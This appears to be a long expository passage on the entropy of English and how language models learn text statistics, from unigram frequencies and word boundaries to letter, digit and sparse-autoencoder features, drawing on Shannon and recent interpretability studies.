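If all 26 letters are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 26, or 4.70 bits per letter. Using the actual letter frequencies lowers it, and so does knowing the preceding letters.

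| Statistics used | 26 letters | 26 letters and the space |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.70 | 4.76 |
| Single letters | 4.14 | 4.03 |
| Pairs | 3.56 | 3.32 |
| Triples | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Whole words | 2.62 | 2.14 |

The figures for triples are less reliable, because Shannon's table of triples left out those that run from one word into the next. No tables existed for longer stretches, so Shannon had a person guess a text letter by letter and calculated bounds on the entropy from the number of guesses. When the person knew roughly the previous 100 letters, the entropy was between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. Shannon warned that estimates for longer stretches are more erratic and depend more on the type of text.

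In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) used four language models in place of human guessers to predict text from the web, and recorded how many bits per character each model's predictions required. With 100 characters of context, the results were within Shannon's bounds, and they kept falling slowly as the context grew to about 10,000 characters. For poetry, one model's predictions required more bits, and its results seemed to level off. Long-range statistics therefore differ between kinds of English, as Shannon expected.

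### The best fixed prediction

Letter frequencies have a special role for a learner that predicts text. Suppose a model has to give the same prediction at every position, whatever came before. It assigns probability qᵢ to symbol i, and its loss at each position is −log qᵢ for the symbol that actually comes next. If symbol i makes up a share pᵢ of the text, the average loss is

L(q) = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ.

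To find the best q, compare this with the loss from predicting the frequencies themselves. For any positive number x, ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Using natural logarithms and summing over the symbols that occur in the text,

L(p) − L(q) = Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ Σ pᵢ(qᵢ/pᵢ − 1) = Σ qᵢ − Σ pᵢ ≤ 0.

The last step holds because the pᵢ add up to 1 and the qᵢ to at most 1. So predicting the symbol frequencies, q = p, gives a lower loss than any other fixed prediction.

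Take a text that repeats "abac" forever. Half of its letters are a, a quarter are b and a quarter are c.

| Prediction for a, b, c | Average loss in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.58 |
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.50 |
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 1.53 |
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 1.82 |

A model that can use the previous letter does far better, with an average loss of 0.5 bits. After b or c the next letter is always a, and after a it is b or c with equal probability. A model that can use the previous two letters can predict the text perfectly. Unigram frequencies (those of single symbols) are therefore the best prediction only for a learner that ignores context.

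The proof doesn't show that a real model will pass through this stage, since nothing forces a real model to ignore context. The way models learn makes it likely, though. A language model computes a score zᵢ for each symbol and turns the scores into probabilities with qᵢ = exp(zᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). If the scores are the same in every context, the slope of the average loss with respect to a score is

∂L/∂zᵢ = qᵢ − pᵢ.

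If the probabilities in the example start out equal, the slope is −1/6 for a and +1/12 for each of b and c, so gradient descent raises the score of a and lowers the other two until the predictions match the frequencies. Every position in the text contributes to this adjustment. An adjustment that applies only after one particular word is learned only from the places where that word occurs, so it usually takes longer.

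Letter and word frequencies are facts about the data, but they depend on the corpus and the choice of unit. Ernest Vincent Wright's novel *Gadsby* (1939) avoids the letter e, so its letter frequencies are quite unlike those of ordinary English. Even in ordinary English, the most common symbol depends on whether spaces are counted. In Shannon's figures, the space is the most common at 18.2%, followed by e at 10.7%. Without spaces, e comes first at about 13%.

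Using larger units changes the frequencies more. If a program cuts the repeating text into the units "ab" and "ac", each makes up half of the sequence and the letter a is no longer a unit. Most language models read tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and a separate program fixes the list of tokens before training. These models directly learn the frequencies of tokens.

### From frequencies to longer patterns

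In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) connected letter and word frequencies to the statistics that researchers use for images. They started by representing each symbol as a one-hot vector, a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. In a three-letter alphabet, a is (1, 0, 0) and b is (0, 1, 0), so the pair "ab" becomes (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0).

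The average of the first entry, over all pairs of neighbouring letters, is the share of pairs that begin with a. The average of the first entry times the fifth is the share of pairs that are exactly "ab". In the repeating text these averages are 1/2 and 1/4. If neighbouring letters were independent, the second average would be 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. Pair (bigram) frequencies play the same role in text as correlations between pixels do in images. Belrose and colleagues proved more generally that every moment of the one-hot sequences (the average of a product of their entries) is the frequency of some n-gram, and vice versa. Their definition of an n-gram includes patterns with gaps, such as "the", any word, then "dog".

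They then looked for evidence that networks learn low-order moments first. For a single input x with mean μ, the average loss expands into

E[L(x)] = L(μ) + L″(μ)·E[(x − μ)²]/2 + L‴(μ)·E[(x − μ)³]/6 + …

The divisors grow quickly, so the later terms should contribute little at the start of training if the derivatives are well behaved. Belrose and colleagues offer this as a motivation rather than a proof, so most of the evidence has to come from the experiments.

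In one set of experiments, researchers trained image classifiers on ordinary photographs and tested them on altered ones. They gave images from one class the means and covariances of another, changing each image as little as possible. For example, if a single pixel had mean 100 and standard deviation 10 in pictures of planes, and mean 150 and standard deviation 20 in pictures of birds, a value of 110 in a plane picture would become 170. After 1,024 training steps, ConvNeXt V2 networks assigned more than 40% of altered CIFAR-10 images to the class whose statistics the images had been given. Random guessing would give 10%, and a classifier that ignored these statistics should score lower, because it would recognise the original object.

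Another test used generated images that matched a class only in its low-order statistics and were otherwise as random as possible. To people, the artificial CIFAR-10 pictures look nothing like planes or birds. During training, accuracy peaked first on images that matched only the distribution of each separate pixel, and later and higher on images that also matched the covariances. Early in training, some networks classified images with independently drawn pixels more accurately than real photographs. By the end, accuracy on the artificial images had often dropped below chance. It hardly dropped for simple datasets such as handwritten digits, probably because means and covariances are enough to produce a recognisable digit.

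For language, Belrose and colleagues used Pythia, a family of transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters whose developers saved copies throughout training. They generated nonsense text that matched the unigram or bigram frequencies of Pythia's training data and measured each copy's loss on it. The loss fell to a low point between steps 64 and 256, earlier for unigram text than for bigram text, then rose until about step 1,024. Up to that point, the models resembled the image classifiers, which relied first on simple statistics and later on statistics the artificial data lacked. The curves barely differed between seeds.

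After that, the loss fell again. Belrose and colleagues attribute this second fall to in-context learning, in which a model adapts to the text in its input without changing its weights. Early in training, the loss was the same at all positions in a nonsense sequence. In copies of the largest model saved later in training, it declined along the sequence, as it would if the model were inferring the kind of text from the earlier part of the sequence. This ability appeared at about the time the loss began its second fall, but the evidence is only a correlation. In the smaller models, the loss rose again late in training.

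A language model can have a low loss on unigram text early in training because it has learned little besides word frequencies. Later in training, it may predict these frequencies because it has detected that the words are in random order. Testing only the finished model would not distinguish these cases.

### The same stages in different architectures

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tested whether models other than transformers go through the same stages. They compared 1,418 copies of networks saved during training. The networks had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters and included the Pythia models, trained on the Pile dataset, and versions of GPT-2 trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

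They also trained 18 small networks on OpenWebText, using six seeds for each of three architectures. One was Pythia's transformer design, which compares each token with all the earlier ones. Another was Mamba, which carries a running summary of the text from token to token. The third was RWKV, a modern recurrent network that works in a broadly similar way to Mamba. For each seed, all three architectures received the same text in the same order, split into the same tokens.

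Michaelov and colleagues tested the model on words in English sentences that did not occur in the training data. For each word, they compared the probability the model gave it with its n-gram probability in the training corpus, for n from 1 to 5. A word's 5-gram probability, for example, is the share of times it came next when the previous four words appeared in the corpus. If the whole sequence never occurred, they used a shorter one and applied a penalty.

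In every model, the correlation with unigram probability peaked first, then the correlation with bigram probability, and so on up to n = 5. As agreement with longer n-grams rose, agreement with shorter ones fell. To separate these influences, they fitted

log P(word) ≈ c + β₁ log p₁ + β₅ log p₅ + β₆s,

where p₁ and p₅ are the unigram and 5-gram probabilities and s measures how close the word's meaning is to the words before it. The weight on word frequency rose steeply at first, while the weight on the 5-gram probability dipped slightly below zero. Then the first fell and the second rose, and finally both levelled off. The timing varied. Larger Pythia models mostly went through these phases in fewer steps than smaller ones, but for GPT-2 the order was reversed.

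When the influence of word frequency peaked early in training, the fit accounted for 86% to 98% of the variance in the models' predictions, depending on the model. The fit then became worse, especially for large models, but never fell below 50%. This is strong evidence that a language model early in training is close to a table of word frequencies, but much weaker evidence that a finished one is. Word frequency kept some influence, since even late in training the models gave common words more probability than the 5-gram probabilities justified.

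Pythia's predictions fitted n-gram word frequencies from OpenWebText almost as well as those from the Pile, its own training data. The models had therefore learned something about written English in general, not just the quirks of one collection. But both collections are large and mostly English, so their common words are bound to have similar frequencies. A model trained on another language would learn different word frequencies.

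The 18 small networks also made very similar predictions. From step 80 onwards, the correlation between any two at the same step was at least 0.93, even across architectures. They were all trained on one corpus, so this comparison does not test the effect of different data. The Mamba and RWKV networks were also small, with at most 169 million parameters, and were trained on only about two billion tokens. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next token may be the main cause of the phases. All their models were trained on this task, so the study cannot separate its effect from that of the text.

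Other findings suggest that models can agree less on short-range statistics than on long-range ones. Scheibner and colleagues found that a model they trained quickly came close to its final performance at short contexts and kept improving at long ones. But when they compared four finished models, three agreed almost perfectly given more than 1,000 characters of context, while all four differed noticeably below 100. They point out that training adds up the loss over thousands of tokens, so a model can do well overall while missing some short-range structure. The models also use different tokens, and the comparison converted tokens into characters using an average, which might affect the results more at short contexts.

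### Agreement in predictions and in internal features

These measurements all concern the models' predictions. Two models that predict the next token well have to give similar probabilities, because the text determines what those probabilities should be. Their internal activity can still differ, because later weights can undo a rotation of it, as with the two pairs of edge filters on a 2×2 patch. Two models could therefore predict identical word frequencies but store them in different places.

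Some direct evidence about internal features comes from Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen, who, as Michaelov and colleagues note, found small groups of weights in Pythia that predict bigrams. These groups persist through training, though they become less distinct. It is unknown whether Mamba and RWKV have similar groups. Individual neurons are much less similar across models than predictions are, since few of the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues compared across seeds had close counterparts.

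Neurons and embeddings can carry information about letters too, but the relation between text statistics and internal features is clearest for whole words. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, started from word embeddings, which are simple models that learn a vector for each word from how often pairs of words occur near each other. If words i and j have frequencies Pᵢ and Pⱼ and occur together with probability Pᵢⱼ, the statistic that matters is

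Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

It is zero if the words occur together as often as chance would predict, and 0.67 if they do so twice as often. Under certain conditions, the inner product of two word vectors (their lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them) equals M for those two words. For the months of the year, M depends almost entirely on how many months apart they are. From this symmetry, Karkada and colleagues proved that the leading coordinates of month number m should be proportional to

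cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12),

which places the twelve months on a circle. They found this circle in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and also in the internal activity of a large language model. The proof covers only the embeddings, so the match with the large model is an empirical result.

The inner products determine the vectors up to a rotation or reflection, which changes only the coordinates, so in this case the data determine an internal feature. The months still formed a circle in the embeddings when Karkada and colleagues deleted every sentence that mentioned two months. The use of many other words varies with the season, and their statistics are enough to put the months in order. The feature therefore depends on a pattern across the vocabulary rather than on a few counts.

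### Untrained models that look more alike

High similarity between the internal activity of trained models may not come from training. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 language models from eight families and compared the models' internal activity. Let X hold one model's responses, with a row for each problem and a mean of zero in each column, and let Y hold another's. Their main measure, centred kernel alignment, is

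CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It is 1 if Y is a rotated copy of X and 0 if no response in one model correlates with any response in the other.

| Models compared | CKA | Shared nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.612 | 0.435 |
| Untrained, with random weights | 0.864 | 0.592 |

The second measure is the overlap between the sets of problems that different models represent as most similar to a given problem. On both measures, the untrained models were more alike than the trained ones. Without the untrained models, a reader might have taken 0.612 as evidence that training had made the models more alike. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from the architecture and that training makes models less alike.

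That conclusion may go too far, because trained models could resemble each other for a different reason than untrained models do. In the comparison of vision models by Mahner and colleagues, for example, untrained networks agreed with each other but hardly at all with trained ones. Comparing each trained language model with untrained ones would help settle whether the same is true of language models. The absolute numbers also need some caution, because Usama and Chang report values of 0.83 to 0.90 for trained models elsewhere in the study and do not explain why this comparison gave 0.612.

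Predictions of word frequency do not have this problem. In Michaelov and colleagues' fits, the influence of word frequency started at or near zero and then rose sharply, so training must have produced it.

### Where one word ends and the next begins

Altair's list also includes dividing a string of text into words. This is a harder case than letter frequencies because it requires a criterion for what a word is, while counting letters requires only a list of symbols. One possible criterion is predictability, since the next letter is usually easier to guess in the middle of a word than at the start of a new one. In one of Shannon's guessing experiments, the person guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly on the first try, and most of the errors came at the beginnings of words and syllables.

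Infants can use a cue of this kind. In 1996 Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport played eight-month-olds two minutes of synthetic speech made of four invented words, such as "bidaku", in random order and without pauses. Within a word, each syllable always led to the same next syllable. At the end of a word, any of the three other words could follow, so the probability of a particular next syllable dropped to one third. Afterwards the infants listened longer to sequences that spanned a word boundary than to the words, which suggests that the words had become familiar.

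Jeffrey Elman reported a similar effect in a small recurrent network in 1990. The network learned to predict the next letter in a stream of simple sentences written without spaces. Its error was high at the first letter of a word and fell as the word went on, so peaks in the error marked most word boundaries.

Hahn and Baroni (2019), in *Tabula nearly rasa*, tested this on a much larger scale. They removed the spaces from English, German and Italian Wikipedia and trained plain recurrent networks and LSTMs to predict the next character. LSTMs are recurrent networks with gates that help preserve information over longer stretches. In each network, they looked for the unit whose activity correlated best with the ends of words. In the LSTMs, these correlations were 0.58 for English, 0.69 for German and 0.57 for Italian.

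They then used probes to detect word endings using either the best single unit or the whole hidden layer. Half of the test positions were word endings, so guessing would give 50% accuracy, and none of the test words had appeared in the probes' training examples.

| What the probe reads | English | German | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit of the LSTM | 77.5% | 80.8% | 75.5% |
| Whole layer of the LSTM | 90.0% | 79.7% | 82.9% |
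| One unit of the plain network | 65.9% | 67.0% | 71.4% |
| Whole layer of the plain network | 76.8% | 75.8% | 75.9% |

Networks can evidently learn a good deal about word boundaries from letter sequences alone. How much they learn depends on the architecture, or possibly on how far training progressed, since Hahn and Baroni stopped every network after 72 hours. They chose one network of each kind per language, so the results do not show how closely networks trained from different seeds would agree.

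The units' errors are more informative than their scores. The German unit divided "Hauptaufgabe" (main task) into its meaningful parts, "haupt", "auf" and "gabe". It often found no boundary inside "Los Angeles" or common phrases such as "bis zu" (up to). The English unit marked a boundary after "but" in the surname "Buttrich" because it had no information about the letters that followed. Hahn and Baroni conclude that the units respond to important boundaries at several levels, and that being a word is a useful but "soft" property.

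In the infants' artificial language, the probability of the next syllable was either 1 or one third, and any threshold between these values gave the same four words. In real text, predictability drops by many different amounts. A strict threshold might keep "Hauptaufgabe" whole, while a looser one would divide it into three. The data could determine how predictable each letter is without determining which drops count as the ends of words. Spaces mark the ends of words in written German, but they follow a spelling convention, and the English equivalent, "main task", is written with a space. Hahn and Baroni also cite the linguist Martin Haspelmath, who argues that no definition of a word works across all languages.

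Written Chinese has no spaces between words, and readers do not always agree on where to divide it. In 1996 Richard Sproat and colleagues asked six native speakers to divide 100 written sentences by marking where they might pause when reading aloud. The average agreement between two speakers was about 76%. Some of the disagreement may be due to the instructions, because people can pause in different places and still have the same idea of a word. But computational linguists who wrote detailed rules for dividing Chinese text also produced several incompatible standards, which differ over compounds and names, among other things.

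## Letters and digits in models that read tokens

Letter frequencies are easy to count in written text, but most language models don't receive text as letters. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list. The model then looks up the embedding for that number, a vector that it adjusts during training. If "cats" is token 8,120, the number doesn't show that the word begins with c or shares three letters with "cat". Any letter feature in such a model must therefore come from how tokens are used.

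This limits what a model can learn about letters. If someone rewrote all the training text in a cipher that replaces each letter with a different one, a tokeniser built from the enciphered text could cut it in the same places and assign the same numbers. The model would then learn the same weights. Training can group the tokens that share a letter, together with the token for that letter on its own, but it can't connect the group to a particular written shape.

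### Neurons for single letters

Gurnee and colleagues found letter features in individual neurons of GPT-2. They trained nothing themselves, but compared existing models that differed only in their seeds, five for each of two model sizes, using the neurons' responses to 100 million tokens. Their comparison with random mixtures of neurons gives each neuron i an excess correlation,

ϱᵢ = average over the other models of (maxⱼ ρᵢⱼ − maxⱼ ρ̄ᵢⱼ).

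Here ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between neuron i and neuron j of another model, and ρ̄ᵢⱼ is the correlation between neuron i and random mixture j. If neuron i's highest correlations average 0.8 with neurons and 0.2 with random mixtures, its excess is 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues counted a neuron as universal if its excess was above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.27%) met this threshold, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

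Some universal neurons are alphabet neurons, which respond most strongly to the token for a single letter and more weakly to tokens that begin with that letter. Gurnee and colleagues found them for 18 of the 26 letters, with several near-duplicate neurons for some letters. The most common universal neurons each respond to one word or part of a word, and are mostly in the first two layers.

The other eight letters may still have features. Their neurons could fall just below the threshold, or the models could spread each feature over several neurons, as InceptionV1 does with some orientations of curves. The 18 that recur are good evidence that alphabet neurons don't depend on the starting weights. However, the models in each comparison had the same architecture, training data and tokeniser. Gurnee and colleagues note that different tokenisers make it hard to compare neurons across model families,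 so it is unclear how far alphabet neurons depend on the tokeniser.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that disabling the universal neurons significantly increased the prediction loss of five GPT-2 models, and that disabling those in the first layer had a disproportionately large effect.

### Reading letters from embeddings

A model can also represent letters without a neuron for each one. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, trained a probe for each letter to predict from a token's embedding whether the token contains that letter. Half of the tokens in each probe's data contained the letter. Different forms of the same word never appeared in both the training and test sets, so a probe could not succeed just because the embedding of "cats" resembles that of "cat".

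| Source of the embeddings | Trained embeddings | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 93.7 | 48.4 |
| RoBERTa | 86.4 | 47.3 |
| GPT-2 | 84.3 | 52.3 |
| BERT (with capital letters) | 78.5 | 47.1 |
| GloVe | 67.6 | 49.6 |

These are F1 scores, which fall with both missed letters and false alarms. Guessing scores about 50. GloVe, an older set of word embeddings, scores well above chance, so even simple co-occurrence carries some information about spelling. The transformers' embeddings contain much more. A multilingual model scored between 76 and 81 on letters from the Latin, Arabic, Devanagari and Cyrillic alphabets.

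Kaushal and Mahowald tested several ways this information could reach the embeddings, including through grammar. About 12% of English words contain a "y", but 85% of adverbs do, so a model that groups adverbs together also roughly groups many words with a "y". The "y" probe's most confident predictions included "selectively", "subtly" and "mechanically".

To find out how much grammar could explain, they gave the probe only each token's part of speech and whether it names a person, place or the like. The probe scored 52.3 with labels from a standard program and 61.2 with probabilities that another program calculated from GPT-J's embeddings. Both scores are far below 93.7, and the second may overstate the role of grammar because those embeddings already contained information about letters.

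Inconsistent tokenisation may also lead models to learn spelling. GPT-J's tokeniser treats "dictionary" as one token if a space comes before it, but otherwise splits it into "d" and "ictionary". The misspelling "dicionary" becomes "d", "icion" and "ary". Kaushal and Mahowald estimated that a long word like "dictionary", with its forms and misspellings, appears as over 200 different token sequences in a large collection of text. A model could learn separately that each of these sequences means roughly the same thing, but spelling is a more general way to relate them.

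They tested this idea on simple word-vector models by randomly splitting some words in unusual ways. Splitting 5% of words this way raised the probe's score from 63.2 to 66.0, but splitting half of them lowered it to 62.3, probably because each token then appeared too rarely. Varied tokenisation can therefore teach a model about letters, but the gain was small and these models were much simpler than GPT-J, so the experiment does not show how much of GPT-J's score comes from varied tokenisation.

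Alphabetical lists, which group words by first letter, are unlikely to be the main source of this letter information, because the GPT-J probe detected letters in second position almost as often as in first (94.5% versus 95.2%).

It is also unclear how much spelling information a language model needs. Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, gave RoBERTa-Large starting embeddings that already encoded the spelling of its tokens, so that a probe could spell 93.5% of unfamiliar tokens from them. They then trained the model to fill in missing words. After the first 1,000 steps, its validation loss stayed within 0.01 of that of a model with random starting embeddings. Either the model with random embeddings quickly learned the spelling information it needed, or the task required very little.

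### Which letters, and in what order

Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, concluded that embeddings do not fully encode spelling, which seems to contradict Kaushal and Mahowald. They tested four models of about seven billion parameters each on tokens of at least five letters. Given a few examples, LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.4% of its tokens correctly, and the weakest model, Amber, spelled 58.9%.

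Hiraoka and Inui then trained probes to name the letter at a given position from the embedding alone. In three of the models, accuracy was above 80% for the first letter but fell steadily at later positions. In Amber, it was low even for the first letter. They also probed later layers while the models spelled out a word. The probes' accuracy at predicting the next letter rose suddenly partway through the network and became almost perfect.

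The two probes had different tasks. Kaushal and Mahowald's had to determine whether a token contains a given letter, such as "e", which has two possible answers, while Hiraoka and Inui's had to name the letter in a given position, such as the fourth, which has 26. Knowing exactly which letters are in "token" still leaves 120 possible orders. Errors on individual letters also accumulate. If each of the 26 yes-or-no answers were right 93.7% of the time, independently of the others, all 26 would be right for only about 18% of tokens.

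Itzhak and Levy's probe, which had to write out the whole word, gave results between these extremes. It spelled 32.9% of unfamiliar tokens exactly from GPT-2's embeddings. The share fell to 17.9% when the researchers removed tokens with embeddings similar to those of the test tokens from the probe's training data. The probe spelled none correctly from random vectors. Embeddings therefore contain a good deal of information about which letters a token has, but less about their order.

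A model can also spell a token without having a general letter feature in its embeddings. A probe is tested on tokens outside its training data, so it succeeds only if the embeddings of tokens with the same letter have something in common. The language model has trained on all of its tokens, so its later layers could store each token's spelling as a separate fact and use the embedding only to identify the token. This would explain why the models spell so much better than probes on their embeddings. It also fits another finding by Hiraoka and Inui, that in three of the four models the sudden improvement came at the layer that drew most heavily on the token being spelled.

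### A first-letter feature with exceptions

First letters are also useful for testing sparse autoencoders, because the first letter of every token is known. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) gave the language model Gemma-2-2B prompts that asked for a word's first letter, and compared linear probes on the model's internal activity with the features of existing autoencoders.

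One autoencoder had a feature that seemed to detect tokens beginning with S. It did not respond to "short", although the probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it. A feature for the word "short" responded instead. The "short" feature's direction overlapped with the probe's S direction about a fifth as much as the main S feature's did, but it responded about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

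Disabling the "short" feature greatly weakened the model's preference for the answer S. When Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from the feature first, disabling the rest had no significant effect. So the model was still using an S direction for "short", but the autoencoder had moved it into the "short" feature, a phenomenon they call absorption.

The autoencoder's preference for few active features explains why this happens. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for the rest of what is specific to "short", with both of length 1 and at right angles. The model's activity for "short" is then s + t, which the autoencoder can describe in two ways:

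| Description of "short" | Active features | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| s and t separately | Two, each with strength 1 | 2 |
| (s + t)/√2 | One, with strength 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both descriptions are exact, but the second has a lower penalty, so training favours a combined feature for "short" and an S feature that does not activate on that word. The same can happen whenever a specific feature occurs only together with a more general one.

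Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, more common one, the autoencoder absorbed the more common feature into the rarer one, as had happened with S and "short". They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate it. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same first-letter test on a newer design.

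### One model, many autoencoders

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) kept the language model fixed and changed only the autoencoder's random seed. They paired the features of two autoencoders one to one, much as Li and colleagues had paired units in AlexNet. They counted a pair as shared if the two features' directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, both for the weights that detect the feature and for those that write it back.

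Two autoencoders trained on a layer of Pythia-160M, each with about 32,000 features, shared only 42% of them. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 features, shared 30%. Among nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

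Absorption is probably not the main reason autoencoders learn different features. Longer training tends to increase absorption, but Paulo and Belrose found that it also increased the overlap between autoencoders. They concluded that an autoencoder gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a model's activity rather than a complete list of the features the model really uses.

The language model was the same each time, so the differences must have arisen in the autoencoders. This could be because the model has definite features that the autoencoders fail to find reliably, or because parts of its activity have no unique division into features.

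Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined this with 96 autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The results depended heavily on the type of autoencoder. ReLU autoencoders penalise the total strength of all features, TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of the strongest features, and JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each feature.

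| Type | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The same layer can therefore seem to have almost no unstable features or a substantial number, depending on the tool. More training reduced instability only up to a point, and with the TopK design about 8% of features were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

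Many of the unstable features concern spelling. Automatically generated descriptions mentioned substrings for 38.9% of unstable features and 11.3% of stable ones. Unstable features also responded less often, and removing them had little effect on GPT-2's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Rare patterns may also be less reliable in the language models themselves. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that models' predictions converged less reliably for rare tokens than for frequent ones.

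Unstable features from different autoencoders spanned similar subspaces, even though individual ones rarely reappeared. This is another example of Altair's point about the choice of basis. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but a feature from the plane had about a 25% chance of reappearing, because the training data did not determine a unique basis for the plane.

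The evidence for this explanation is weaker in GPT-2, because the unstable features had an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, and even two unrelated subspaces of that size would overlap considerably. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that all unstable features arise in this way.

They also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, and most of the stable features disappeared. Stability therefore depends on something the language model learned, not just on the autoencoder. Automatic descriptions of the random model's features still often scored well, so a convincing description is not good evidence that a feature is real.

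These results indicate that most of the instability comes from the autoencoders, though some probably reflects parts of the model's activity that have no preferred basis. But a stable feature isn't necessarily one the model uses. Absorption lowers the penalty whatever the seed, so autoencoders trained from many different seeds could learn the same S feature that omits "short". Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in ReLU autoencoders, the most stable type in the table.

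### Periodic number features

Numbers pose a similar problem to letters, since the token for 347 does not show that the number ends in 7. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, each a single token in the Llama 3 tokeniser. They used a Fourier transform to measure how strongly the embeddings vary with each period as the numbers increase. For example, a pattern that depends only on the last digit has a period of ten.

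All the language models and word embeddings examined, including transformers, recurrent networks and GloVe, had spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10. Replacing each number's embedding with the number's frequency in the training text, which involves no model, produced the same spikes, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others.

A spike does not mean that a simple classifier can read the last digit from the embedding. Fu and colleagues prove this with an embedding that has only one coordinate. Write a number as n = 10m + r, where r is its last digit, and set

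e(n) = A·r + B·m.

With A = 1 and B = 0.001, all numbers ending in 3 lie between 3 and 3.1, and the ten possible last digits form ten separate clusters. With A = 1 and B = 5, the numbers 7 and 12 both map to 7, and the digits are mixed along the whole line. A linear classifier can divide the line into at most ten intervals, so in this second case it does barely better than guessing.

The power at period 10 is nevertheless the same in both cases, because it depends only on the average position of the numbers with each last digit, and B shifts all ten averages equally. Even with B = 5, it is four times the power at neighbouring periods, so the spike is still visible.

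Fu and colleagues trained models of roughly 300 million parameters on about ten billion tokens of text to find out when real models make the last digit readable. The scores below show how well a linear probe reads the last digit, adjusted so that 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Model and training | Score |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 85 |
| Transformer, trained with a different optimiser | 72 |
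| Transformer, with no two numbers able to interact | 45 |
| Transformer, with numbers swapped between documents | 29 |
| Transformer, with numbers drawn at random by frequency | About 0 |
| LSTM | About 0 |
| LSTM with residual connections | 39 |

The optimiser is the rule that changes the weights in response to errors. Residual connections carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. The spikes persisted under all the changes to the text, even when the numbers were drawn at random. They reflect how often each number occurs, whereas a readable last digit also requires information about the contexts in which numbers appear. The ordinary LSTM, trained on the same text as the transformer, had even more power at period 10, but its embeddings varied so much in other ways that the digits overlapped.

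No optimiser was best for every architecture. The optimiser that gave the transformer its higher score gave Mamba-2 a slightly lower one (77 compared with 80). But the result is robust under suitable conditions. In existing language models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, probes for periods of 2, 5 and 10 were almost perfect.

The tokeniser's effect was clearest when Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on addition. In one setup, numbers had up to nine digits, and the tokeniser split long numbers into blocks of three. To add the blocks 700 and 500, the model has to write 200 and carry 1, which means calculating a remainder after division by 1,000. With both optimisers, probes could recover the last digit almost perfectly from the embeddings these models learned. When all numbers and sums fitted into one token, the models did not need to calculate this remainder. The probes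 then stayed near chance, and the periodic patterns varied with the optimiser and the seed.

The periods depend on how people write numbers. Models trained on addition in base 10 learned periods of 2, 5 and 10, while models trained in base 15 learned 3, 5 and 15. In the models trained on ordinary text, remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9 were hardly readable, although they are as much properties of a number as its last digit is.
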